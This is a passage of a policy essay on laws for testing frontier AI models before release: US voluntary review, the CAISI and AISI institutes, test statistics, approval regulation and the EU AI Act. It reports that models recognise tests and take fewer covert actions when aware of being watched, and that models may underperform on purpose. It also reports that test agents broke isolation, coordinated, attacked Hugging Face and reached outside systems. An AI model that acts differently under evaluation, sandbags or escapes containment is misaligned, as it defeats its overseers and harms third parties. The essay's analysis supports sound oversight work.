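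A developer that takes part gives the government access to its model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. This period matches the first stage of the NSA review under the bill, but the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A developer can decline to take part, and one that does take part can release its model whatever the government finds. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, Gottheimer accepted that "good actors" had cooperated over Mythos but argued that the country couldn't count on this always being the norm.

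The public knows very little about how the framework operates. An official confirmed in August that the administration had finished it but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was still unpublished a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to the text, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to Britain, whose institute depends on American companies for most of the models it tests.

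Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and an episode in June suggests why a voluntary scheme can feel like one. On 12 June, the government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. According to Sexton, the order came after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests, not after a systematic evaluation. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or what had changed. Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and received very different treatment. One case can't establish favouritism, but this one weakens the claim that the alternative to mandatory review is no government interference. Under a statute, a developer would at least know what the officials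 were looking for and when they had to finish.

#### The two government institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does most of the civilian testing in the United States. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

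One joint project shows what such an agreement can achieve. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent and could take control in about half of their attempts. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had no power to order this, but it didn't need that power because the company plainly wanted to know about the flaws.

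CAISI's position is fragile, however. Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes, so an administration could close or redirect it. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and considers this too little for systematic testing. One House bill applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, which is more than six times CAISI's annual budget. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, but testing would stay optional. A draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would also have developers enter "voluntary agreements" for classified and unclassified evaluations.

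The British institute, AISI, has a larger public record of testing but no statutory powers either. The European Commission can legally require access to a model to evaluate it, whereas AISI has to ask. Companies have often agreed on generous terms. In the same September 2025 account, OpenAI said it had given AISI versions of its models without the usual refusals, early prototypes of its safeguards and some internal policy documents. AISI returned more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. It publishes some of its findings, as it did for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, but does not certify any model as safe and cannot delay a release.

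These examples are the best argument for voluntary testing. A company may share more information, and share it earlier, when the tester can't use it against the company. If the NSA's findings could block a launch, the company's lawyers would probably review every document first, and its engineers might stop mentioning weaknesses that nobody had asked about. Testers in a voluntary program can also change their methods in a week, without amending a regulation.

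But under a voluntary agreement, the company decides when the test begins, what the tester sees and whether to keep cooperating. A firm in a close race has the strongest reason to withhold a model or offer it two days before launch, and a tester without legal powers can only accept or decline what it is offered. A legal requirement is therefore most useful for developers that would not have volunteered. A statute could guarantee a minimum of access and testing time for every covered model without replacing the agreements, and CAISI and AISI could keep negotiating for more.

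Private evaluators could supply some of the missing staff. Gottheimer accepts that they can help developers but says they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Clearances matter most for weapons, where a realistic test may draw on secret information. The argument is weaker for most cyber tests because companies already employ many of the people with the relevant skills.

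### What a result proves

When a model breaks into a simulated network, testers should check that it did not cheat, for example by finding the answers or exploiting a fault in the scoring. If it did not, there is little doubt that it can break in under those conditions. A failure to break in is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may have used poor instructions, given it the wrong tools, stopped too early or been unlucky.

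A model that can do a task may still fail every attempt in a short test by chance. A model that succeeds 26% of the time, for example, would fail ten attempts in a row in about one test in twenty, because 0.74 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.05. Ten failures out of ten therefore rule out only success rates above roughly 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that a model succeeds in fewer than one run in a hundred, a tester would need about 300 runs without a success. Running them one after another during a 30-day review would leave less than two and a half hours for each, though a tester with enough computing power could run many at once.

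More runs do not help if every run has the same defect. The calculation assumes that the testers drew out the model's full ability, a process called *elicitation*. There is no standard way to tell when elicitation is complete, and an attacker with months to spare may find better instructions or tools than the testers did. A report that testers found no dangerous ability is therefore hard to interpret unless it also states how many people worked for how long, which version they tested, with which tools and safeguards, and what they left out. Even Sexton, who wants every frontier model vetted before release, concedes that "Deeming a model safe is an assessment, not a scientific fact."

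#### Models that recognise tests

A second difficulty is that a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models could tell tests from real use. They asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets as one or the other. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's leading models at the time, scored 0.83, against 0.92 for a group of human judges. Both models and people spotted tests more easily when the task involved using tools over many steps, as tests of cyber abilities do.

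A second study from 2025 found evidence that models can act on their recognition of a test, not just report it when asked. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information. In their tests, the training reduced the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers changed how aware it was of being tested, it took fewer covert actions when more aware and more when less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

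Both studies concern models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the exact figures will have changed, but the trend that Bengio and colleagues reported gives little reason to expect the problem to have shrunk. It affects tests of what a model *tends* to do more than tests of what it *can* do. A test of tendencies loses most of its value if the model behaves well only when it detects a test. To spoil a capability test, the model has to underperform on purpose, and testers can look for signs of this, for instance by training the model briefly on the task and seeing whether its score jumps. They need deeper access for that than an ordinary customer gets, which is another reason for a statute to define access.

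#### Tests that models have outgrown

A test can also be too easy to measure what it should. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. In late 2025 its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR explained that it did not have enough long tasks to set a reliable upper limit. The model was close to the limit of what the tests could measure, and stronger models have appeared since.

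AISI's cyber tests also stopped measuring the limit of a model's ability in 2026, once Mythos Preview could complete both simulated networks. It did not succeed on every attempt, so the networks can still show some differences between models. But if a legal threshold lies above the hardest task in a test, a regulator can't tell even from a perfect score whether the model has crossed it. OpenAI's Critical threshold is in roughly this position, above what AISI's undefended networks test.

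The same will happen to the classified benchmark under the executive order unless the agencies keep adding harder tasks. Secrecy prevents developers from training their models on the questions, but it also means outside researchers can't notice when the benchmark has become too easy or has errors. The agencies could publish the scores of older models and a few retired tasks without revealing the current tasks.

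How to treat an inconclusive result is therefore one of the most important choices in an evaluation law. In August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities, it treated the uncertainty as a reason for more caution and more tests. Under the American AI Security Act, by contrast, the developer may go ahead if the government runs out of time. Lawmakers may have good reasons not to let a slow agency delay a product indefinitely, but running out of time is not evidence that a model is safe. The model that takes longest to test may well be the one with abilities that the testers' tools can't measure.

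### When the test causes the harm

Testers have to ask a model to try breaking into computers to find out whether it can. In 2026, several developers lost control of such tests, and models reached real organisations that had no part in the tests.

The largest known case is the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) cites Roll Call for OpenAI's statement that the attack "occurred during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. Some commentators called the agents "rogue", but researchers objected that the word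 makes software sound too human, since the agents were pursuing a goal that people had set.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* says Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The company disclosed the first three in July and blamed misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Meta has also disclosed a test in which a model reached beyond its environment. These companies have more experience testing frontier models than almost anyone, so it would be rash to assume that a government agency new to the work would do better.

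Legislators have been slow to treat testing as a hazard. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order dangerous systems shut down, appeared two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. But according to Broadband Breakfast, an incident counts under the bill only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and the company offers the system to others. The attack seems to meet neither condition. The September White House accord, which six companies signed, says they should keep their models from hacking systems in unintended ways during training as well as deployment, but it is voluntary.

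An exemption for tests makes some sense, because a model that attacks a simulated network in a laboratory does no harm, and officials don't need a report each time. The exemption should end once a model reaches a system whose owner never agreed to the test, because the owner suffers the same harm whether the model was a product or a test subject.

A law that mandates testing increases this risk because it adds tests that might not otherwise have happened, often on the strongest models with their safeguards off. It would be odd for such a law to regulate developers but not testers. The requirements it should place on testers follow fairly directly from what went wrong in 2026.

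The first requirement is *containment* strong enough for the ability being tested. Testers don't know in advance how capable the model is, so they have to build for the most capable model that is plausible. For the most dangerous cyber tests, this probably means a network with no physical route to the internet, not just software rules that forbid its use. Someone outside the evaluation team should try to break out of the environment before the model goes in.

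Containment conflicts to some extent with the need for valid results. A sealed laboratory with invented companies and no live websites looks like a test, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Opening the environment would make it more realistic but also more dangerous. Testers can reduce the conflict by copying real systems into the laboratory in detail, but this is expensive. Where they can't, a law should favour containment and require testers to disclose in their report that the test was artificial.

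Testers also need to watch the model while it works and have the authority to stop it. In the Hugging Face case, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A tester who only reads the logs a week later is too late to prevent a breach. If a model escapes, the tester should have to tell the victim at once and report to an authority that did not run the test.

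The NSA could run the model on its own computers or on the developer's. Taking a copy of the weights would give spies a second place to steal them from. If the NSA tests on the developer's computers, the developer may see the questions, so the NSA could hardly use classified ones. Neither choice is clearly better in every case. The statute should at least hold the tester to the same security standard as the developer and require it to delete any copy after the review.

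Choosing the NSA raises a problem that would not arise with CAISI. Gottheimer and Lawler chose the NSA because it has cyber experts and access to secrets. But the agency also breaks into foreign networks, and a model that can find unknown software flaws would help it do that. Companies might reasonably fear that the NSA would use a safety review to collect hacking tools. A law could forbid the agency to use a submitted model for anything except the evaluation, and require it to report any new flaws the model finds to the software's makers.

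Victims also need a remedy. California's Attorney General could sue OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, but suing a federal agency is harder because the government has only partly waived its immunity from lawsuits. If Congress mandates testing, the same statute should provide compensation for anyone harmed by a model that escapes from a government laboratory.

Copying a realistic network, sealing it and checking the seal could use up much of the bill's 30-day review, and a tester who is running late would be tempted to skip the check. The 30 days should therefore start only when the developer has handed over everything the tester needs and the environment has passed its own inspection, and the count should stop if containment fails. To prevent the agency from using preparation as an excuse for delay, the law could set a separate deadline for it and fund the agency to keep its test environments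 ready between reviews.

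## How tests and frameworks are joined, and who decides what

A law can require both model evaluations and safety frameworks without connecting them. The NSA could find a dangerous ability in a model while the developer, relying on its own framework and tests, saw no reason to add safeguards. A mixed regime therefore needs a rule about how a test result changes the developer's obligations. There are four main designs: the result can trigger safeguards the developer promised in its framework, check the developer's claims, serve as evidence in a safety case, or be a separate condition for release.

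### Four designs

In the *trigger* design, a framework pairs each capability threshold with safeguards, and a test result triggers those safeguards. OpenAI's framework worked this way for Astra, and SB 53 makes such promises binding. But developers set their own thresholds, so similar models can be treated very differently. Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that frameworks differ in how often developers test and how wide a buffer they leave between a test result and a threshold. They also differ in what developers promise to do about a dangerous model, such as deleting its weights or only pausing development.

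The state could set the thresholds itself. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes a common scale of four risk levels, each with examples of what a model at that level can do. On its illustrative scale for autonomy, a model reaches Level 3 if, for instance, it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The developer may then deploy it only with safeguards that reduce the real-world risk to medium. If a model might reach Level 4 before the next round of tests, the developer must stop developing it until suitable safeguards are in place. A model also reaches a level if it can do any unlisted task of equal difficulty or consequence. This rule closes a loophole but brings back much of the subjective judgment that Ayobami wanted to remove.

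He bases the proposal on bank regulation. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks made up the economic scenarios they used to test their own finances. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve supplied common scenarios, and banks ran them through their own models. For AI, the state would similarly define the dangerous ability, and the developer, which knows its model best, would test for it.

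In the *checking* design, the developer makes claims about its model and its safety practices, and the state tests whether they are true. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) favours this design. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint for a federal law, would have government teams test models against federal standards and the thresholds in each developer's framework. A second team would inspect the developer's safety practices, much as Federal Reserve staff continuously supervise the largest banks. ARI wants both because they catch different failures. A test can reveal that a model crossed a threshold and the developer did nothing, and an inspection can reveal that the developer never ran a test it had promised.

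Outside auditors could do some of this work if they had enough access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines such auditing as rigorous third-party verification based on deep, secure access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that would hold up even against deception. It says that even the best current third-party assessments of AI lack features standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information.

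In the *safety-case* design, the developer uses test results as evidence in an argument that the model is safe enough, and a regulator judges the argument. No result triggers action by itself. OpenAI, for example, would have to explain what GPT-5.5's results on AISI's undefended network imply for defended ones, and the regulator could challenge the explanation. The design thus requires a written judgment about what the results mean, which a simple threshold does not. However, the developer also chooses which evidence to present, so the regulator needs enough expertise to notice what is missing.

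In the *gate* design, a model has to pass an official examination before release, whatever its developer's framework contains. The NSA review in the American AI Security Act comes close, although it ends in recommendations and lapses if the agency does not finish in time. A gate protects the public even when a developer's framework is poor. But that protection depends heavily on how good the examination is, and a gate at release does not cover the developer's internal use of the model.

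The usual division of work in each design is as follows:

| | Trigger | Check on claims | Safety case | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the acceptable risk level? | Developer, unless the state defines the thresholds | Developer, subject to any minimum the state sets | State in broad terms; developer argues what this means for its model | State |
| Who writes the framework? | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, but passing the gate does not depend on it |
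| Who runs the test? | Developer | Developer first, then the state or an auditor | Developer; regulator may repeat tests | State, or developer under state supervision |
| Who decides on release? | Developer, bound by its framework | Developer, unless a failed check leads to an order | Developer, if the regulator accepts the case | State |
| Who answers for harm? | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, unless the statute protects approved models |

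A legislature can combine the designs, for example by using triggers during training, when no outsider could examine every new version of a model, and adding a gate before release.

### What a second check adds: an invented example

Suppose developers finish 100 frontier models, of which 5 are too dangerous to release and 95 are safe. A government test catches 80% of the dangerous models, and a review of the developers' frameworks catches 60%. Each check also wrongly flags 10% of the safe models. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

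The test alone lets through 1 dangerous model and stops 9.5 safe ones on average. Now suppose that either check can stop a release and that their errors are independent, so a dangerous model that the testers miss is no more likely than any other dangerous model to get past the reviewers. A dangerous model gets through only if both checks miss it, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, so on average 0.4 of the 5 dangerous models pass. A safe model gets through only if neither check flags it, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The other 19% of safe models, about 18, are stopped.

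If a model is stopped only when it fails both checks, they catch 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, of the dangerous models. That lets 2.6 dangerous models pass, more than with the test alone, but stops only about 1 safe model. A legislature could create this rule unintentionally, for instance by letting a developer release a model that failed the government's test as long as reviewers approved the developer's framework.

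The results also change if the errors are not independent:

| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 1 | 9.5 |
| Either check can stop a model; independent errors | 0.4 | about 18 |
| Both checks must object; independent errors | 2.6 | about 1 |
| Either check can stop a model; review catches only what the test already caught | 1 | 9.5 to 19, depending on how far the false alarms overlap |

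In the last row, the review still catches 60% of dangerous models but prevents no dangerous releases, because the test had already caught those same models. The review could also prevent more releases than it would if the two checks were independent. If it catches the one dangerous model that the test misses, no dangerous model is released. With the same success rates, the number of dangerous models released can therefore be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how often the two checks miss the same models.

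The second check should therefore use different evidence from the first. Reviewers who rely mainly on the developer's test report will tend to miss whatever the testers missed. If a model deliberately underperforms in tests, for example, it never appears to cross a threshold, and the reviewers may correctly conclude that the developer has kept all its promises. They would be more likely to notice a problem if they also examined security logs, spoke to staff, and looked at how the developer used the model internally.

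*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, supports this approach. It recommends supplementing capability thresholds with evidence about a model's behaviour, its developer's governance and how far outsiders can audit both. It also advises against combining these into one score, because they can change in different ways when developers optimise for a measure or decide what to disclose. The survey presents this as a cautious hypothesis about a recurring pattern, so a regulator could not use it to determine how independent any two checks would be.

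### Who sets the acceptable risk level

All of these checks need a definition of "too dangerous". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from *risk thresholds*, which state how likely and how severe a harm is allowed to be. A hypothetical risk threshold might allow at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths. Whoever sets such a number must first decide which scenarios it covers.

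A risk threshold alone gives a developer little guidance on how to act on a test score, because somebody still has to estimate how much a given ability raises the risk. Koessler and colleagues consider this extremely hard. They also warn that a developer that must stay below a risk threshold has an incentive to estimate the risk as low. They therefore suggest using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, alongside other considerations, but not as the sole basis of a strict rule.

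Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, are more doubtful about numerical estimates. They point out that an estimate for a rare catastrophe may give a very broad plausible range instead of a clear line. They recommend thresholds with a margin of safety. For example, if experts thought a model became dangerous when half its attacks succeeded, a developer might have to act once a fifth did. They would also rather have "good, not perfect" thresholds than wait for better data.

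Who should set the acceptable level of risk is partly a separate question from how to measure it. The public bears most of the risk, and expertise in machine learning gives a company no special authority to decide how much the public should accept. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds", though they also want companies to start experimenting with them. According to Raman and colleagues, 27 countries and the European Union announced at the 2024 Seoul summit that they intended to define thresholds for severe risks, and companies promised to do the same.

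Developers still mostly set the acceptable level of risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. However, these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and didn't always make clear who had the authority to decide. The state could reasonably set the acceptable level of risk, developers could propose capability thresholds that would keep them within it, and a regulator could have the power to reject those proposals.

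### Three positions on who sets the standard

Even if the state sets the acceptable risk level, someone has to decide what developers must do to meet it. ARI wants the government to write minimum standards. *From Principles to Rules* would give developers broad principles and let them work out the details under close oversight. *Certified Safe* would require the state to approve each model.

#### Minimum standards from the government

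Under ARI's blueprint, developers would still write their own frameworks, but these would have to meet federal standards. Each framework would cover five areas of risk: weapons capable of mass harm, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, which includes loss of human control. For each area, the developer would have to explain how it tests the model, why those tests are sufficient, which results require a response, and when it will notify the government. The rules would apply to firms that have trained or begun training a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

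The regulator would revise the standards periodically, drawing on companies' practices, government analysis and independent research. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require it of all developers in the next revision. It could also relax a technical requirement if safety science improved, but never in a way that lowered the public's margin of safety.

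The best argument for a federal minimum is the developers' record. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments over the past two years, and no outside standard prevented it. The clearest case is Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. A federal minimum would have let Anthropic weaken its policy only to a level that also bound its competitors, which would have reduced the competitive pressure Anthropic gave as its reason.

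ARI also argues that the government already intervenes without clear rules. In June 2026, besides restricting Anthropic's models, the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. Published standards would make such decisions more predictable.

The main objection is that the government may not know enough to write good standards. If it draws heavily on what companies already do, it may only give legal force to practices that SaferAI scored poorly. ARI tries to avoid this by insisting that the regulator use its own judgment rather than just average industry custom, but that requires an expert agency, which the United States does not yet have. The ban on lowering the margin of safety also depends on being able to measure that margin. When a new test replaces an old one, it may be hard to tell whether the standard has become stricter or weaker.

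#### Principles that harden into rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with broad requirements, such as reducing risk to "an acceptable level". Developers would decide how to meet these requirements, with regulators and third parties watching closely. More of the requirements would become specific rules as good practices emerged and regulators gained expertise.

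Their best argument is that a regulator can judge a company's approach more easily than it can design one. In testing, for example, different models can require different elicitation methods, and the developer's staff know which ones work. An official who prescribed a method in advance might choose one that worked for last year's model but missed the abilities of the next. The official could still examine the developer's method and ask why it omitted an obvious technique. Broad principles also give developers a reason to invent better safeguards, whereas a company gains little from improving on a safeguard it is required to use.

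After examining nine safety practices, Schuett and colleagues concluded that regulators could already specify in detail what information companies must report. Security rules could be moderately specific, because national security experts know a good deal about protecting valuable secrets. They thought requirements for evaluations and safety frameworks should stay fairly abstract for now.

One objection to broad principles is that developers can use them to justify almost anything. Stelling and colleagues found that the companies' frameworks are already so vague that it is difficult to predict what a company would do. An "acceptable level" of risk constrains a developer only if someone outside the company can reject the developer's interpretation.

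*From Principles to Rules* anticipates much of this. It accepts that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and proposes giving regulators investigative powers and perhaps stationing them permanently in companies' offices. Developers might also have to submit a safety case before each deployment. California's SB 53 gives developers similar freedom over the content of their frameworks but includes very little of this oversight. Its weaknesses are therefore better evidence against broad principles without oversight than against the paper's full proposal.

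The proposal also depends heavily on timing. It calls for governments to build regulatory capacity "urgently". Schuett and colleagues assumed in 2024 that regulators had, or would soon have, some of the expertise to judge companies' practices. CAISI's small budget suggests that the United States has been slow to build that capacity. Schuett and colleagues also say that more rules may be preferable where adequate safety measures exist and policymakers can put them into words. Some governance measures arguably meet both conditions now.

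#### Approval by the state

*Certified Safe* (2024) goes furthest by proposing *approval regulation*. Under this system, a firm may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The United States already regulates new drugs and aircraft designs this way. The proposal follows the aircraft process most closely and would create a new federal agency for AI.

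A developer would need authorisation before training any model above a high computing threshold. It would have to describe the model, estimate how its abilities would develop during training, and show that its security measures were in place. During training, the agency would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one.

After training, the developer would run the experiments and explain how the results satisfied the requirements. The agency would have full access to the model and would repeat a sample of the experiments, possibly without telling the developer in advance which ones. This would let a fairly small agency deter cheating. If a developer had faked 5 of 100 experiments and the agency repeated 20 at random, it would have about a two-in-three chance of repeating at least one of the faked ones. An approval would specify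 how the developer could deploy the model and which safeguards it had to maintain.

The strongest reason for requiring approval is that some harms cannot be fully undone after release, and a penalty comes too late to prevent them. *Certified Safe* cites Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that an American company sold in 1937 after testing its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Authorisation before training would also cover theft of the model and risky use inside the company.

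The history of drug regulation also suggests that short review deadlines are risky. The 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration at most 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, the same limit that the American AI Security Act would give the NSA. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly in other countries.

Drug regulators know far better than AI regulators what to test for. They can measure toxicity and run clinical trials, but no agency yet has a complete list of requirements that would show a frontier model is safe, or reliable experiments to test each requirement. *Certified Safe* acknowledges this and warns that highly specific requirements could give an illusion of safety while missing something important. It suggests that the first lists lean towards broad principles, citing *From Principles to Rules*.

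Delay is another problem. The median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, but even 11 months is longer than the usual gap between a developer's frontier models. *Certified Safe* predicts that AI reviews will be faster because most experiments on models take far less time than a clinical trial and developers could submit results as they became available. It still describes delay as one of the hardest problems for approval regulation because, in its view, no American developer's lead lasts more than a year.

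Under all three proposals, someone outside the company would judge whether its safety measures are adequate. The proposals differ mainly in when that judgment happens and what the developer may do in the meantime. The tests are still too immature for a full approval system for most risks. The case for minimum standards is stronger, at least for governance and reporting, where regulators already know what to require. Principles with close oversight are better suited to the choice of tests and technical safeguards, but only if the overseer has the staff and powers to reject a developer's choices.

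### When the developer and the state disagree

Suppose the government's testers think a model needs stronger safeguards, but the developer thinks it is ready for release. The law has to settle who must prove their case and whether the developer may release the model during the dispute. Since disputes can outlast a model's commercial life, the rule on release may matter more.

Under approval regulation, a developer cannot release a model until it has proved that the model meets the requirements. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action Senate AI Roadmap* also makes the developer responsible for proving that a system is suitable for release. Under *Certified Safe*, an agency that could not verify that a model met a requirement could ask for more experiments or better arguments. If the agency concluded that the model could not meet the requirement as it stood, the developer could change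 the model or the conditions of release. Changing the model would mean repeating many of the tests, so a more limited release would often be quicker.

The main reason to put the burden of proof on the developer is that it holds most of the evidence. It knows how it trained the model, which tests it ran, and what its staff noticed. If the state had to prove danger, a developer could help its case by investigating less. But no developer can prove that a model lacks every dangerous ability, so a fair requirement would be to show that the model meets a published standard, including a stated margin for what the tests can't detect.

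ARI says development or deployment should halt while the developer and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. Under its proposal, senior officials could also order an immediate halt in an emergency that the standards don't cover, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. To get an extension, the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would likewise make the Secretary of Commerce justify an order to suspend a model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

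This difference is sensible. In an ordinary dispute, the developer knew the standard in advance and could prepare its evidence. In an emergency, officials are acting on a danger that no published standard covers, so a court should check that they have good reason. The law would have to define the two carefully, because the government could otherwise avoid the heavier burden by presenting an emergency as an ordinary dispute about safeguards.

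In the invented example, if the government's test and the framework review make independent errors, they disagree about roughly 19 of the 100 models. Releasing all the disputed models would let out 2.2 dangerous ones, while halting them all would delay 17.1 safe ones. Halting is therefore the better rule in this example if releasing a dangerous model does more than about eight times as much harm as delaying a safe one.

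For harms on the scale of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, a delay of a few weeks would probably meet that condition, but a delay of a year might not, especially if the model would have helped defenders find software flaws or researchers develop medicines. The law should therefore halt disputed models but provide a quick way to resolve disputes. For instance, it could send each case to a small panel, independent of both sides, that must seek new evidence and can allow a limited release in the meantime.

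### Whether approval protects the developer

If an approved model later causes harm, its developer may argue that it did everything the government asked. Whether this works as a legal defence depends largely on the statute, as two US Supreme Court rulings on medical products show. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked injured patients' claims under state law that the device was unsafe, because Congress had included a clause limiting state requirements for devices. The law on drugs had no equivalent clause, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Court let a patient sue over a prescription drug's warnings even though the Food and Drug Administration had approved them.

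Under ARI's blueprint, passing an examination would never give a developer immunity, a *safe harbour* (protection from liability for those who follow specified rules) or even a presumption that it had acted properly. The draft Great American AI Act would also keep ordinary claims for harm, though it would override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. The override would expire after three years, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Under the draft, SB 53's framework duty might no longer apply, but a person harmed by a model could still sue its developer for negligence.

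A developer might reasonably object that passing a demanding examination should earn it some legal benefit. Without one, it has less reason to cooperate beyond the minimum, and it may worry that what it tells the examiners will later help someone sue it. Protection from liability could also attract developers to a voluntary scheme they would otherwise avoid.

The case against protecting developers from liability is stronger when the scheme is mandatory, because they have to join anyway. An examiner sees a model for a few weeks and may miss a danger that its developer knows about or discovers later. If approval ended the developer's liability, the developer would have less reason to report such a danger or fix it quickly. People harmed by the model would also find it hard to sue the agency instead. A developer should at least lose any protection if it withheld relevant information from the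 examiners or ignored a problem that appeared after approval.

Liability can't replace approval or oversight, however. *Certified Safe* argues that negligence is hard to prove when even experts understand frontier models poorly, and that the damages from a very large disaster could exceed everything the developer owns. It adds that courts are unlikely to hold a company liable for following standard industry practice, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to encourage better safeguards.

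That last point also limits what ARI's rule could achieve. Even without a formal presumption, a developer could show a court that it had met the federal standard, and a judge or jury might well treat that as good evidence of reasonable care. A low standard could then weaken liability in practice, even though the statute gave no immunity. If Congress wants developers to remain responsible for more than the official minimum, the law should state that the standards are a minimum and that developers must act on any further danger they know of.

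## The regimes of the European Union and China

The European Union has the most complete mixed regime now in force. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and manage their risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes a safety framework that developers can use to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has also been able to test models itself and fine developers. China has required pre-release tests for longer, but mainly to control the content that AI services produce.

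### One model's route to the European market

The *EU AI Act* (2024) applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". A model falls into this category if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that they do if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

A developer can work out in advance whether a model will cross this threshold. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter, or weight, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 300 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, which is enough to fall under the EU's rules but not SB 53's.

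Suppose a company that has signed the Code settles on this training plan on 1 March 2027 and hopes to release the model in Europe on 1 October. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which means by 15 March, probably before the model exists. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission then decides, and it keeps a public list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk.

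The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) sets out the main duties. A provider must evaluate its model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

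Article 55 doesn't specify which tests a company should run or how much risk is too much. The Code's chapter on safety and security supplies most of that detail for companies that have signed it.

### The framework and the model report

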